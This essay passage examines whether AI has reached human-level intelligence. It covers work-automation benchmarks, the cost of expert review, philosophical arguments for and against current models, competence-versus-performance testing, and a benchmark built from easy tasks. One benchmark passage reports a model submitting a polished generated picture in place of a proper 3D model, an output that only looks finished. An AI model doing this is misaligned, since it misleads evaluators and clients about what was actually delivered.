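When the test launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), citing the public ranking, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 was second at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third at 20.8%. Systems did best on sound effects, logos, reports and looking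 up data. They had the most trouble with projects that have many parts which must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

Some of this improvement came from changes to the test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, the systems being tested had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The later scores are therefore a better guide to what the models can do, but comparing them with the earlier scores is a poor way to measure how fast the models improved.

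The evaluators have to open the files as well as look at the pictures. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% that people gave it.

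### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects to the required standard. The scoring rules can't explain much of this gap, because both benchmarks compare an AI's work with a professional's and count a tie in the AI's favour.

The kind of work is a more likely cause. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, usually producing text or office documents. The freelance projects mostly require images, sound, video or 3D models, which language models handle less well. The limited choice of software probably made this worse. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and some other standard programs don't run on the Linux computers the systems used, so the systems had to work with weaker substitutes.

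Task length seems a less convincing explanation, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take under two hours and get worse as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human working time rose. The models failed at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished in minutes some drawing and coding jobs that would take people hours. The estimates of human time are also rough. The professionals who reviewed the public GDPval tasks put the median at five hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives 2.34 hours for the same set.

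Neither score estimates the share of paid work that AI can do. GDPval leaves out mainly physical occupations, such as Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner, and the Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Even within computer work, the overall share would depend on how much weight writing reports gets relative to making animations. Under OpenAI's charter, each task's weight would be its economic value, but neither benchmark samples tasks in proportion to that value.

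### A bar that no single person reaches

Nobody can do most jobs, so one person would score low on a test that covers many of them. A lawyer who matched other lawyers half the time, and never matched the professionals in GDPval's other 43 occupations, would score about 1% if each occupation counted equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval in 2025. If the Remote Labor Index had equal numbers of projects in its 23 categories, a freelancer who could do everything in one category and nothing in the others would score about 4%. The 2.5% AI score at launch, which looked like near-total failure, was not far below that.

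These figures are a serious problem for anyone who uses a low score to rule out human-level AI, because a system can fall short of specialists in nearly every occupation and still have a wider range than any person who ever lived. Mazeika and colleagues recognise that their standard combines the skills of many specialists, whereas *A Definition of AGI* compares a system with one well-educated adult.

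Nilsson's emphasis on teaching offers one reply. Most adults can't do most jobs today, but they could learn many of them, and a human-level system should be able to learn them too. But "any of the thousands of jobs" is still too much to ask of one person, who lacks the time and probably the talent to learn them all. A fairer test would draw jobs at random from those that an ordinary adult can learn in, say, three months, give a person and the system the same training, and compare their work. Andrew Ng's proposed test, which involves several days of work not announced in advance, is similar but uses a skilled professional as the standard.

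There is also an economic case for the higher bar. An employer who needs a bookkeeper compares the system with bookkeepers, and doesn't care that bookkeepers can't draw floor plans. So a standard that combines specialists is the right one for predicting how AI will affect employment. It is also a demanding standard for certification, because a single system that met it across all jobs would have outdone every individual. But failing it doesn't show that a system is below the level of a person.

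### Tasks are only part of a job

People often have to find out what the task is as part of their job. In GDPval, the instructions explain the task, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

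The Remote Labor Index has similar gaps. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Much of what makes people good at their jobs involves one or the other. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, gave Fable 5.2 a task with delayed results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects. To find these projects, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Readers can judge the plan immediately, but it will take a year to find out whether the business makes $20,000.

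Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. Brand and Burnham expect systems that score highly on these benchmarks to change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time deciding what to delegate and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

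A defender of the employment test can answer that working out what a client wants is also a task, so this is an argument for better benchmarks. Nilsson's test was always about whole jobs. Researchers have started to fill some of the gaps. The dataset that accompanies *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, with a median of six reference files each where GDPval has one. Epoch AI has gone further by testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the scoring criteria on average. In a later round with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are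 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Epoch is one small research organisation, so these results are weak evidence about nursing or retail. But they suggest that some of the models' remaining weaknesses are in the work that other benchmarks leave out to make scoring easier.

### Ability and adoption

Counting the jobs AI has taken over would badly underestimate what it can do, because employers can have good reasons not to use a capable system. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Regulation and customers' preferences are also barriers. Nilsson's wording avoids this problem, because he wrote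 that most paid tasks "could be automated", not that they would be.

For computer work, running the model costs very little, but someone has to check what it produces. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the effect. Suppose an expert has the model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't better than their own work. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed for the review, w is the chance that the model's work is better, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On the public GDPval tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

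| Model | Comparisons won | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, but using it this way would have saved them only about 11% of their time. Using GPT-4o would have slowed them down. A model as fast as GPT-5 that won every comparison would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if an expert still spent 109 minutes on each review.

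The formula somewhat underrates the models, because an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. When other professionals examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. However, they rated about 3% of these losing results catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. An employer who can't tell in advance which results those are has to keep paying for the review, however good the average result is.

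## The case that no decisive test is needed, or possible

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we credit people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without any decisive test. An employer hiring a bookkeeper, for example, may check her sums and references but doesn't ask her to prove that she has general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that the same reasoning now applies to language models. Other writers reject the search for a decisive test because they think "human-level" doesn't name a single threshold that a test could detect.

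### The evidence we accept from other people

Chen is a philosopher, and his three co-authors work on machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition: a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They see no need to make the "almost all" in this most-tasks reading more exact. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the article, they argue that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

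For less obvious cases, they point to how we judge each other. We can't see directly whether another person understands something, so we infer it from conversation, behaviour and problem solving, and we grow more confident as evidence accumulates. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a stranger explains a tax form, jokes about it and finds a mistake in the instructions, the best explanation is that she understands it. We also expect her to be able to do many things we haven't seen her try.

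According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for UC San Diego, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is the Turing-test level, meaning basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged in February that frontier models had reached the first two, and they don't require the third because hardly anyone reaches it. The Riemann proof has since become a candidate for the third level, although a mathematician steered that project.

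They also say that general intelligence needn't be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal, since no individual can do every cognitive task. The second point amounts to rejecting the every-task reading. General intelligence also needn't work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar case by comparing language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than today's machines but already general-purpose.

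Some of their answers to objections would make existing tests much less relevant. They reply to the complaint that language models invent facts by saying that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. If so, GPT-5's score of zero for avoiding invented facts in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would matter little. A reader on Daily Nous objected that a professor can usually tell you the limits of her knowledge, whereas nobody can predict where a model will go wrong. That difference is real, but researchers can measure it by asking people and models how confident they are in their answers and counting the errors.

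Their answer to the objection about learning is weaker. Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples while a model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both had to learn an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the one who needed a year. Chollet uses "intelligence" to mean this ability to learn new skills efficiently. Chen and colleagues assume that intelligence is skill, which is the point in dispute.

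Chen and colleagues also argue that a system doesn't need goals of its own, because an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent. Nor does it need to do physical tasks. People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, they say, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his mind. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this argument about physical tasks puzzling, because the article measures general intelligence by what humans can do but treats it as a human-centred bias to count tasks that humans do with their bodies. Chen and colleagues could answer that lifting a pot isn't a cognitive task, but they would then need a rule for which tasks are.

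### Whether a model's passes mean as much as a person's

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that test results don't establish general intelligence, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and companies train models on the test questions or on synthetic data much like them. They cite medical research in which models still answered correctly after the researchers removed key information from the questions, and became unreliable after small changes. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without the information it should depend on has reached it some other way. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to benchmarks in general, because a correct answer doesn't show how the model produced it.

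This is a good argument against treating a high score as proof, but a weaker one against Chen and colleagues, who say that no single test is decisive and rely on many kinds of evidence together. The medical example also shows that testers can find shortcuts with cleverer tests, which is a reason to improve behavioural evidence rather than abandon it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and claim that we cannot infer from similar behaviour alone whether the process behind it supports judgement or reliable generalisation. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, yet nobody credits pigeons with flexible reasoning for this. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was, but used different criteria. When the evidence was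 mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

But those confident verdicts are themselves behaviour. The models seemed to match people when the researchers compared only final ratings, but comparing confidence and reasons revealed a difference. So the study supports the narrower claim that agreement on one measure can hide disagreement on another.

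Two of their other arguments are weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption is weak evidence of low ability. They also play down models' proofs for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, saying that some of the problems stayed open because few people had worked on them. That objection would not apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove.

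In the same Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better reason to treat people and models differently. He says an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including what we know about where the behaviour came from. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we learned that a large team had spent years making objects that look like apples. Similarly, knowing that a speaker is an ordinary human without a phone is relevant evidence, and using it isn't prejudice against machines.

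Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio between how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. If broadly able models would win an olympiad gold medal nine times in ten, and narrow models trained heavily on olympiad problems would win one six times in ten, a gold medal raises the odds that a model is broadly able by a factor of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. For a teenager the factor is far higher, because hardly anyone wins a medal without also being able to follow a recipe or read a map. In models, strong maths can occur without other basic abilities. On the schoolchildren's tasks, models with perfect maths scores did no better than chance at mental rotation.

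So Maudlin's argument succeeds against the claim that the same evidence should count equally for a model and a person, but it doesn't show that no amount of evidence would be enough. Maudlin thinks no amount would be, and appeals to the kind of machine Block imagined, which stores every answer. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models aren't intelligent.

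The evidence also has to come from one system. When a person chats, wins medals and gives sensible advice, these are all evidence about that one person. But Chen and colleagues credit frontier language models as a group, and the Turing-test result they mention is GPT-4.5's. One commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks what the "it" is when we ask whether it is intelligent, and doubts that there is a natural line between one model and the next, or even between two conversations. Testers can draw a line by naming a model and its harness, but then they can't count tests that another model passed.

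### Known mechanisms and good imitations

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) denies that people and language models are two black boxes that we can judge alike by their outputs. Engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text from statistics. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we don't need to suppose that they understand anything. We have no such alternative explanation for people. To establish AGI, researchers would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

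He is right that we know more about how models came to exist than about how minds did, and Maudlin's argument explains why that matters. But knowing that a model predicts text tells us very little about what it can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both predict text, yet GPT-5 did far better on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that the field has built highly capable systems but "we do not understand why we were successful".

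Vannacci's condition also seems impossible to meet. A machine's mechanism produces everything the machine does, so a complete account of how it works would always count against its intelligence. He says that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how a machine whose designers understood it could ever qualify. A complete neuroscience would explain people's behaviour just as fully. Vannacci could reply that people would still be intelligent, because our concept of intelligence comes from them, but that would not make his condition fairer to machines.

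Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, attacks the definition. He finds three faults in it:

- It is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence.
- It is too broad, because a good imitation would satisfy it. Defining gold as a yellow metal has the same fault, since pyrite is yellow too.
- It lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, and doesn't say what intelligence is. Feser's own answer is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

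The first complaint is partly right. Chen and colleagues give some meaning to "cognitive" by listing mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work as examples of the domains they mean. But the examples don't settle whether driving or lifting a pot counts, which is the gap Story found.

The other two complaints concern what Feser calls genuine intelligence. He denies that the question calls for an inference to the best explanation. We know that the stage magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic, however baffling the trick, because we know what kind of methods magicians use. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so we know in advance that they only simulate thought and that better performance would only make the simulation more convincing.

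The comparison fails for many intellectual tasks. A magician only appears to saw a woman in half, but a proof that passes a computer check is a proof, whatever produced it. Feser can still say that the machine didn't understand the proof, but that leaves open whether it matches people at proving theorems. If "human-level" means matching people at intellectual tasks, his argument doesn't apply. If the term also requires understanding, no test result could count against his view, and he would accept this because he regards his view as a conceptual point.

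### How the verdict depends on the mix of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) presents the second view mathematically. He rejects "human-level" as a definition because nobody has fixed the comparison group. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or rule for combining the results. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) make the same complaint about AI companies' definitions, any of which could mean the best human at each task, a random human or an average one. They conclude that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

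Majumdar replaces the comparison with people by a definition that has several blanks to fill in. A system is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks T, a distribution μ (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. It then has to satisfy nine conditions, such as adapting to a new task within the budget and judging its own chances of success accurately. His main results depend on the condition he calls breadth:

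P( score on t ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task t drawn from μ

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed, so 1 − δ corresponds to the share q in the most-tasks reading.

His first theorem is that the verdict can change when μ changes. The system in the earlier example passes nine tasks out of ten and fails at reading a clock. With δ at 0.1, it just meets the condition if the ten tasks come up equally often, because it passes 90% of the time. If clocks come up 20% of the time, it passes 80% of the time and fails the condition. The theorem is correct but not very surprising, since splitting the clock task into five had much the same effect.

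The second theorem is about how easily a verdict can flip. If the system fails any task, we can build a new mix by moving weight onto that task until failures exceed δ. Majumdar says this shows that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can overturn the verdict, but his proof requires a change larger than δ. The size of the change needed depends on how close the system is to the limit. If it fails 2% of tasks and is allowed to fail 10%, the new mix has to put at least eight more percentage points of weight on tasks it fails. Only a system exactly at the limit, like the one with the clock, can lose its status through an arbitrarily small change.

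Majumdar's own theorem suggests that a notion of AGI can be independent of the mix, although he also infers that none can be. He proves that a system's lowest average score across all mixes is its score on its worst task, because the least favourable mix contains only that task. A system that reaches the pass mark on every task in T therefore passes under every mix. This is the every-task reading, which is well defined once somebody has chosen T and the pass marks.

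An examiner who sees a finite sample of tasks cannot decide correctly for every possible task mix μ, because some mixes put the system barely above the limit and others barely below it, and samples from the two look almost identical. When the system is further from the limit, a modest random sample from an agreed mix is enough.

The other result relies on Rice's theorem, from computer science. By this theorem, no program can inspect the code of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error. But this rules out only a single infallible procedure for all programs, and an examiner usually wants to assess one system and can accept a small chance of error. It is also doubtful whether Rice's theorem applies here,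 because it covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited time and memory, and if T is finite, an examiner can run the system on all of T.

The theorems apply to people as well as machines. Whether someone counts as a competent driver depends on how much of the test takes place on ice, so examiners fix the route. Majumdar's argument then reduces to a demand that AI tests be specified in the same way. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) helps somewhat. It rates models on separate scales of ability and reports that the resulting rankings don't depend on the benchmark's mix of questions. But ranking models on each scale doesn't settle how much each ability should count.

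### Why no benchmark covers everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that even a large and varied benchmark is not a reasonable choice of mix. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The rooms follow no system (one is for carrots, another for things that tickle), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

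Raji and colleagues examine benchmarks that people treated in much the same way. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, which one of its creators called an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English-language tasks. The designers of a test of general ability should choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of vision or language, but Raji and colleagues find that these designers mostly chose tasks that were easy to obtain. The benchmarks therefore lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the broad ability they are supposed to measure. Earlier tests of speech recognition and translation were easier to validate, because researchers could compare the test with the practical job.

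Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and write only about narrower claims to generality, but their argument applies to AGI with more force, since understanding English is a small part of what people can do. A finite test could represent all intellectual tasks if its tasks were drawn at random from a complete list, just as a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters can represent millions. Nobody has such a list, and people keep inventing new tasks. GDPval came closer to one than most benchmarks by starting from statistics on occupations and pay, but it covers only part of paid work.

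*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that developers can train on any task exact enough for a benchmark, which can inflate scores. Benchmarks can also miss things that a system can do, because getting the best out of a frontier system is expensive and testers who need hundreds of runs can't afford long or complicated tasks.

Many benchmarks and definitions also count only cognitive tasks, by design. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to separating cognitive intelligence from physical and social intelligence. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) similarly argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and doesn't work mainly in isolated individuals. If so, a typed exam taken alone tests only a fragment of human intelligence, and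 no pass mark on it would show that an AI system is human-level.

Hawking is a weak answer to this. He lost the use of his body as an adult, after a childhood spent handling objects and playing with other children, so his case shows that intelligence can survive paralysis, but not that it can develop without a body. Machines are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics but couldn't lift a pot onto a pad, a much wider gap between the two abilities than is found in people. Even so, Astra learned its mathematics from people who had bodies and colleagues. Mitchell's objection has more force for tasks that look cognitive but draw on physical or social experience, such as judging whether a sofa will go round a staircase or noticing that a client has lost patience.

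### Clear cases on either side

Vague words can still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they contrast people with calculators. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), who oppose a single threshold, accept part of this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. They say that for any formula that turns a system's abilities into one score, another formula is about as plausible and gives a very different score. Yet they grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

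One way to make the reply precise is to check the verdict under every reasonable weighting instead of picking one. Suppose everyone agrees on a list of ten tasks. They also agree that each task should have a weight between 5% and 20%, and that a human-level system must pass tasks worth at least 90% of the total weight.

| Tasks passed | Weighted share passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 100% | Human-level under every weighting |
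| Nine | 80% to 95% | Depends on the weighting |
| One | 5% to 20% | Not human-level under any weighting |

Majumdar's framework allows for this, because he objects only to claims that name neither a distribution nor a limited class of distributions. The reply therefore refutes the claim that "human-level" is meaningless. A chess program belongs in the bottom row, and a system that matched people at everything on the list would belong in the top row.

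It helps much less with the systems people are arguing about. Chen and colleagues give physical tasks no weight and LeCun gives them a great deal, and a range wide enough to include both views puts today's best models in the middle row. Further progress won't necessarily move them out of it. A man who keeps losing hair will eventually be plainly bald, because hair loss varies along only one dimension. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that intelligence has a great many dimensions, and that AI systems will probably go on combining superhuman strengths with weaknesses that few people have. In the example, the system that passes nine tasks could double its score on any of them and still stay in the middle row until it learned to read the clock.

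## When a failure on an easy task shows a missing ability

A system that misreads a clock may not understand clocks, or it may have received a picture too blurred to show the minute hand. On the most-tasks reading, one failure matters only as a sign of others, so testers need to know which explanation is right. A system that doesn't understand clocks will probably have trouble with timetables too, whereas a system that received a blurred picture just needs a sharper one.

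Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to decide whether a failure shows a missing ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that AI researchers should handle this problem the same way, by using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, including the internal rules and states behind an ability. Performance is what it does when someone prompts it to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

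Babies apparently know that unsupported objects fall, even though they drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect it. When psychologists showed infants an object floating with nothing under it, the infants stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface. So babies may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may only be because their vocal tracts can't produce speech. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Signing doesn't require a vocal tract suited to speech, so this failure was much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language.

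### Experiments that removed the obstacle for machines

Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make image-recognition software mistake a cat for a dog. Some researchers concluded that machines process images very differently from people, but the software reads exact pixel values, while people look at a screen with imperfect eyes. In an experiment Firestone describes, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that still fooled them. Those changes also made the cat look doglike to people, who took it for a dog when they saw the picture briefly.

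Some programs confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would volunteer that answer, but the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't reply "grey bars on a swirling background". In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, and the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

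A third case is less convincing. Most of these programs answered "elephant" when shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues then trained programs on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the object, and these programs answered "cat". Firestone takes this to show that the original programs could have used shape all along but had never needed to. However, training changes a program. The experiment shows that software of this kind can learn to rely on shape, but not that the original programs already could, and this difference matters when testing one particular system.

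Firestone also applies this scrutiny to a failure by image-recognition networks and concludes that it shows a real deficit. Kim and colleagues trained nine such networks on simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Poor human eyesight can't explain the gap, because people do better on this task, and the networks chose between the same two answers as people did. The networks date from before 2020, so the result isn't evidence about current models.

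### Counting letters in a word the model can't see

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) names two errors people make when they judge language models by human standards. Auxiliary oversight is treating a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something incidental to that ability caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a success because the model achieved it differently from how a person would.

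The letter-counting mistake that people mocked in 2024 doesn't by itself show that language models can't count. The models usually receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. "Strawberry" might arrive as three numbers standing for "str", "aw" and "berry". Those numbers don't indicate how many r's the word contains, so the model has to have learned how each fragment is spelled before it can count them. A person who can count would have the same difficulty if told only that a word consists of items 301, 87 and 4112 on a list they had once studied.

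A tester can remove this obstacle by typing the word with spaces between the letters, so that the model receives each letter separately. If the model now counts correctly, it can count, and its trouble was with spelling. If it still fails, the tester has some reason to suspect the counting itself, and could check by asking the model to count how often "red" appears in a list of colours. Concluding from the original mistake alone that the model can't count would be auxiliary oversight. If the model instead gets the right answer by writing a line of code, insisting that it hasn't really counted the letters would be mechanistic chauvinism, unless the test was meant to show what it could do without code.

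The original mistake still counts against the model if "human-level" means matching people on every task. Literate adults can count the letters in "strawberry", and a model that can't falls short of them on that task, whether or not tokenization is the cause. But the mistake is weak evidence that the model would also miscount coins or chairs.

The required answer format can also cause a model to fail an easy task. In a common psychological test, someone puts an object away and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the test-taker has to say where the first person will look for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model without training in following instructions may fail to answer in the required form, yet assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one. The survey adds that researchers often give people instructions and practice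 trials but give models neither.

The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math CSAT questions* (2026) describes a reporter's informal test, in November 2026, of three AI tools on the reading and mathematics parts of South Korea's university entrance exam. The free version of Perplexity left two questions unanswered because it couldn't reliably recover a chart and a graph from the PDF files. Claude Opus 5.5 received garbled formulas from the same kind of file, converted the pages to images and answered all 74 questions correctly. Perplexity's two blanks show that the file format was an obstacle it couldn't get past, but not whether it could have read the chart and the graph.

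Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure is to look inside the model. For instance, if researchers found that a model represented the correct count but lost it before answering, they would have good evidence that it could count despite its wrong answer. But a pattern in the model's internal activity might match the correct answer and still play no part in how the model works. To rule this out, researchers would have to alter the pattern and see whether the model's answers changed.

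### Tasks that people fail and machines don't

Claude estimated that its 74 exam answers took less than five minutes. Students prepare for that exam for years, and most make mistakes. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle* describes a similar pattern on the US medical licensing exam, where most models easily answered the questions that people most often got wrong. People don't conclude from those mistakes that medical students lack general intelligence.

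Part of the reason is what "human-level" means. People's scores set the standard h(t), so the standard is low when people do badly at a task, and people in general can't fall below it. A test of whether machines match people therefore has to treat the two differently. This doesn't justify holding machines to a higher standard than people actually reach, a mistake critics can easily make if they imagine how people would perform instead of measuring it.

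*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) discusses how people and models are held to different standards on grammar. Linguists usually treat a person's errors as slips that reveal nothing about what the person knows, while a model may have to score near 100% before anyone credits it with knowing the rule. If memory limits excuse people's errors, comparable limits should excuse a model's; otherwise, the comparison has to count people's errors too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other creatures against an exaggerated picture of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics of AI have examined machines' performance sceptically but paid very little attention to how they choose and score the human performance they compare it with.

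Failure on an easy task can also mislead because models don't find the same questions hard as people do, as the medical exam shows. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may have failed at something that is easy for people but hard for it, and that it doesn't need to master before it can do algebra.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built its latest benchmark from such failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, 316 of which include an image. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

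The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models had no web search or code. To pass a family on the main score, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, so one mistake in sixteen answers fails the family.

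Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They sorted a trial set of 500 questions into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or obeying an instruction to avoid something, and then wrote new questions for each. A seed had to meet three criteria:

- **Simplicity:** the task and the way a model fails it are easy to explain.
- **Relatability:** people can solve it with common sense or perception, without expert knowledge.
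- **Shock value:** a failure looks absurd beside what the model can otherwise do.

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues also gave each candidate seed four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. Removing questions too easy to tell models apart is sensible for a benchmark, but the resulting scores don't estimate how often models fail easy tasks in general. For example, a designer might keep only the 50 questions that models failed out of 1,000 everyday ones. A later model that failed a tenth of the new test would have failed five of the original 1,000 questions, plus any it missed among the 950 discarded.

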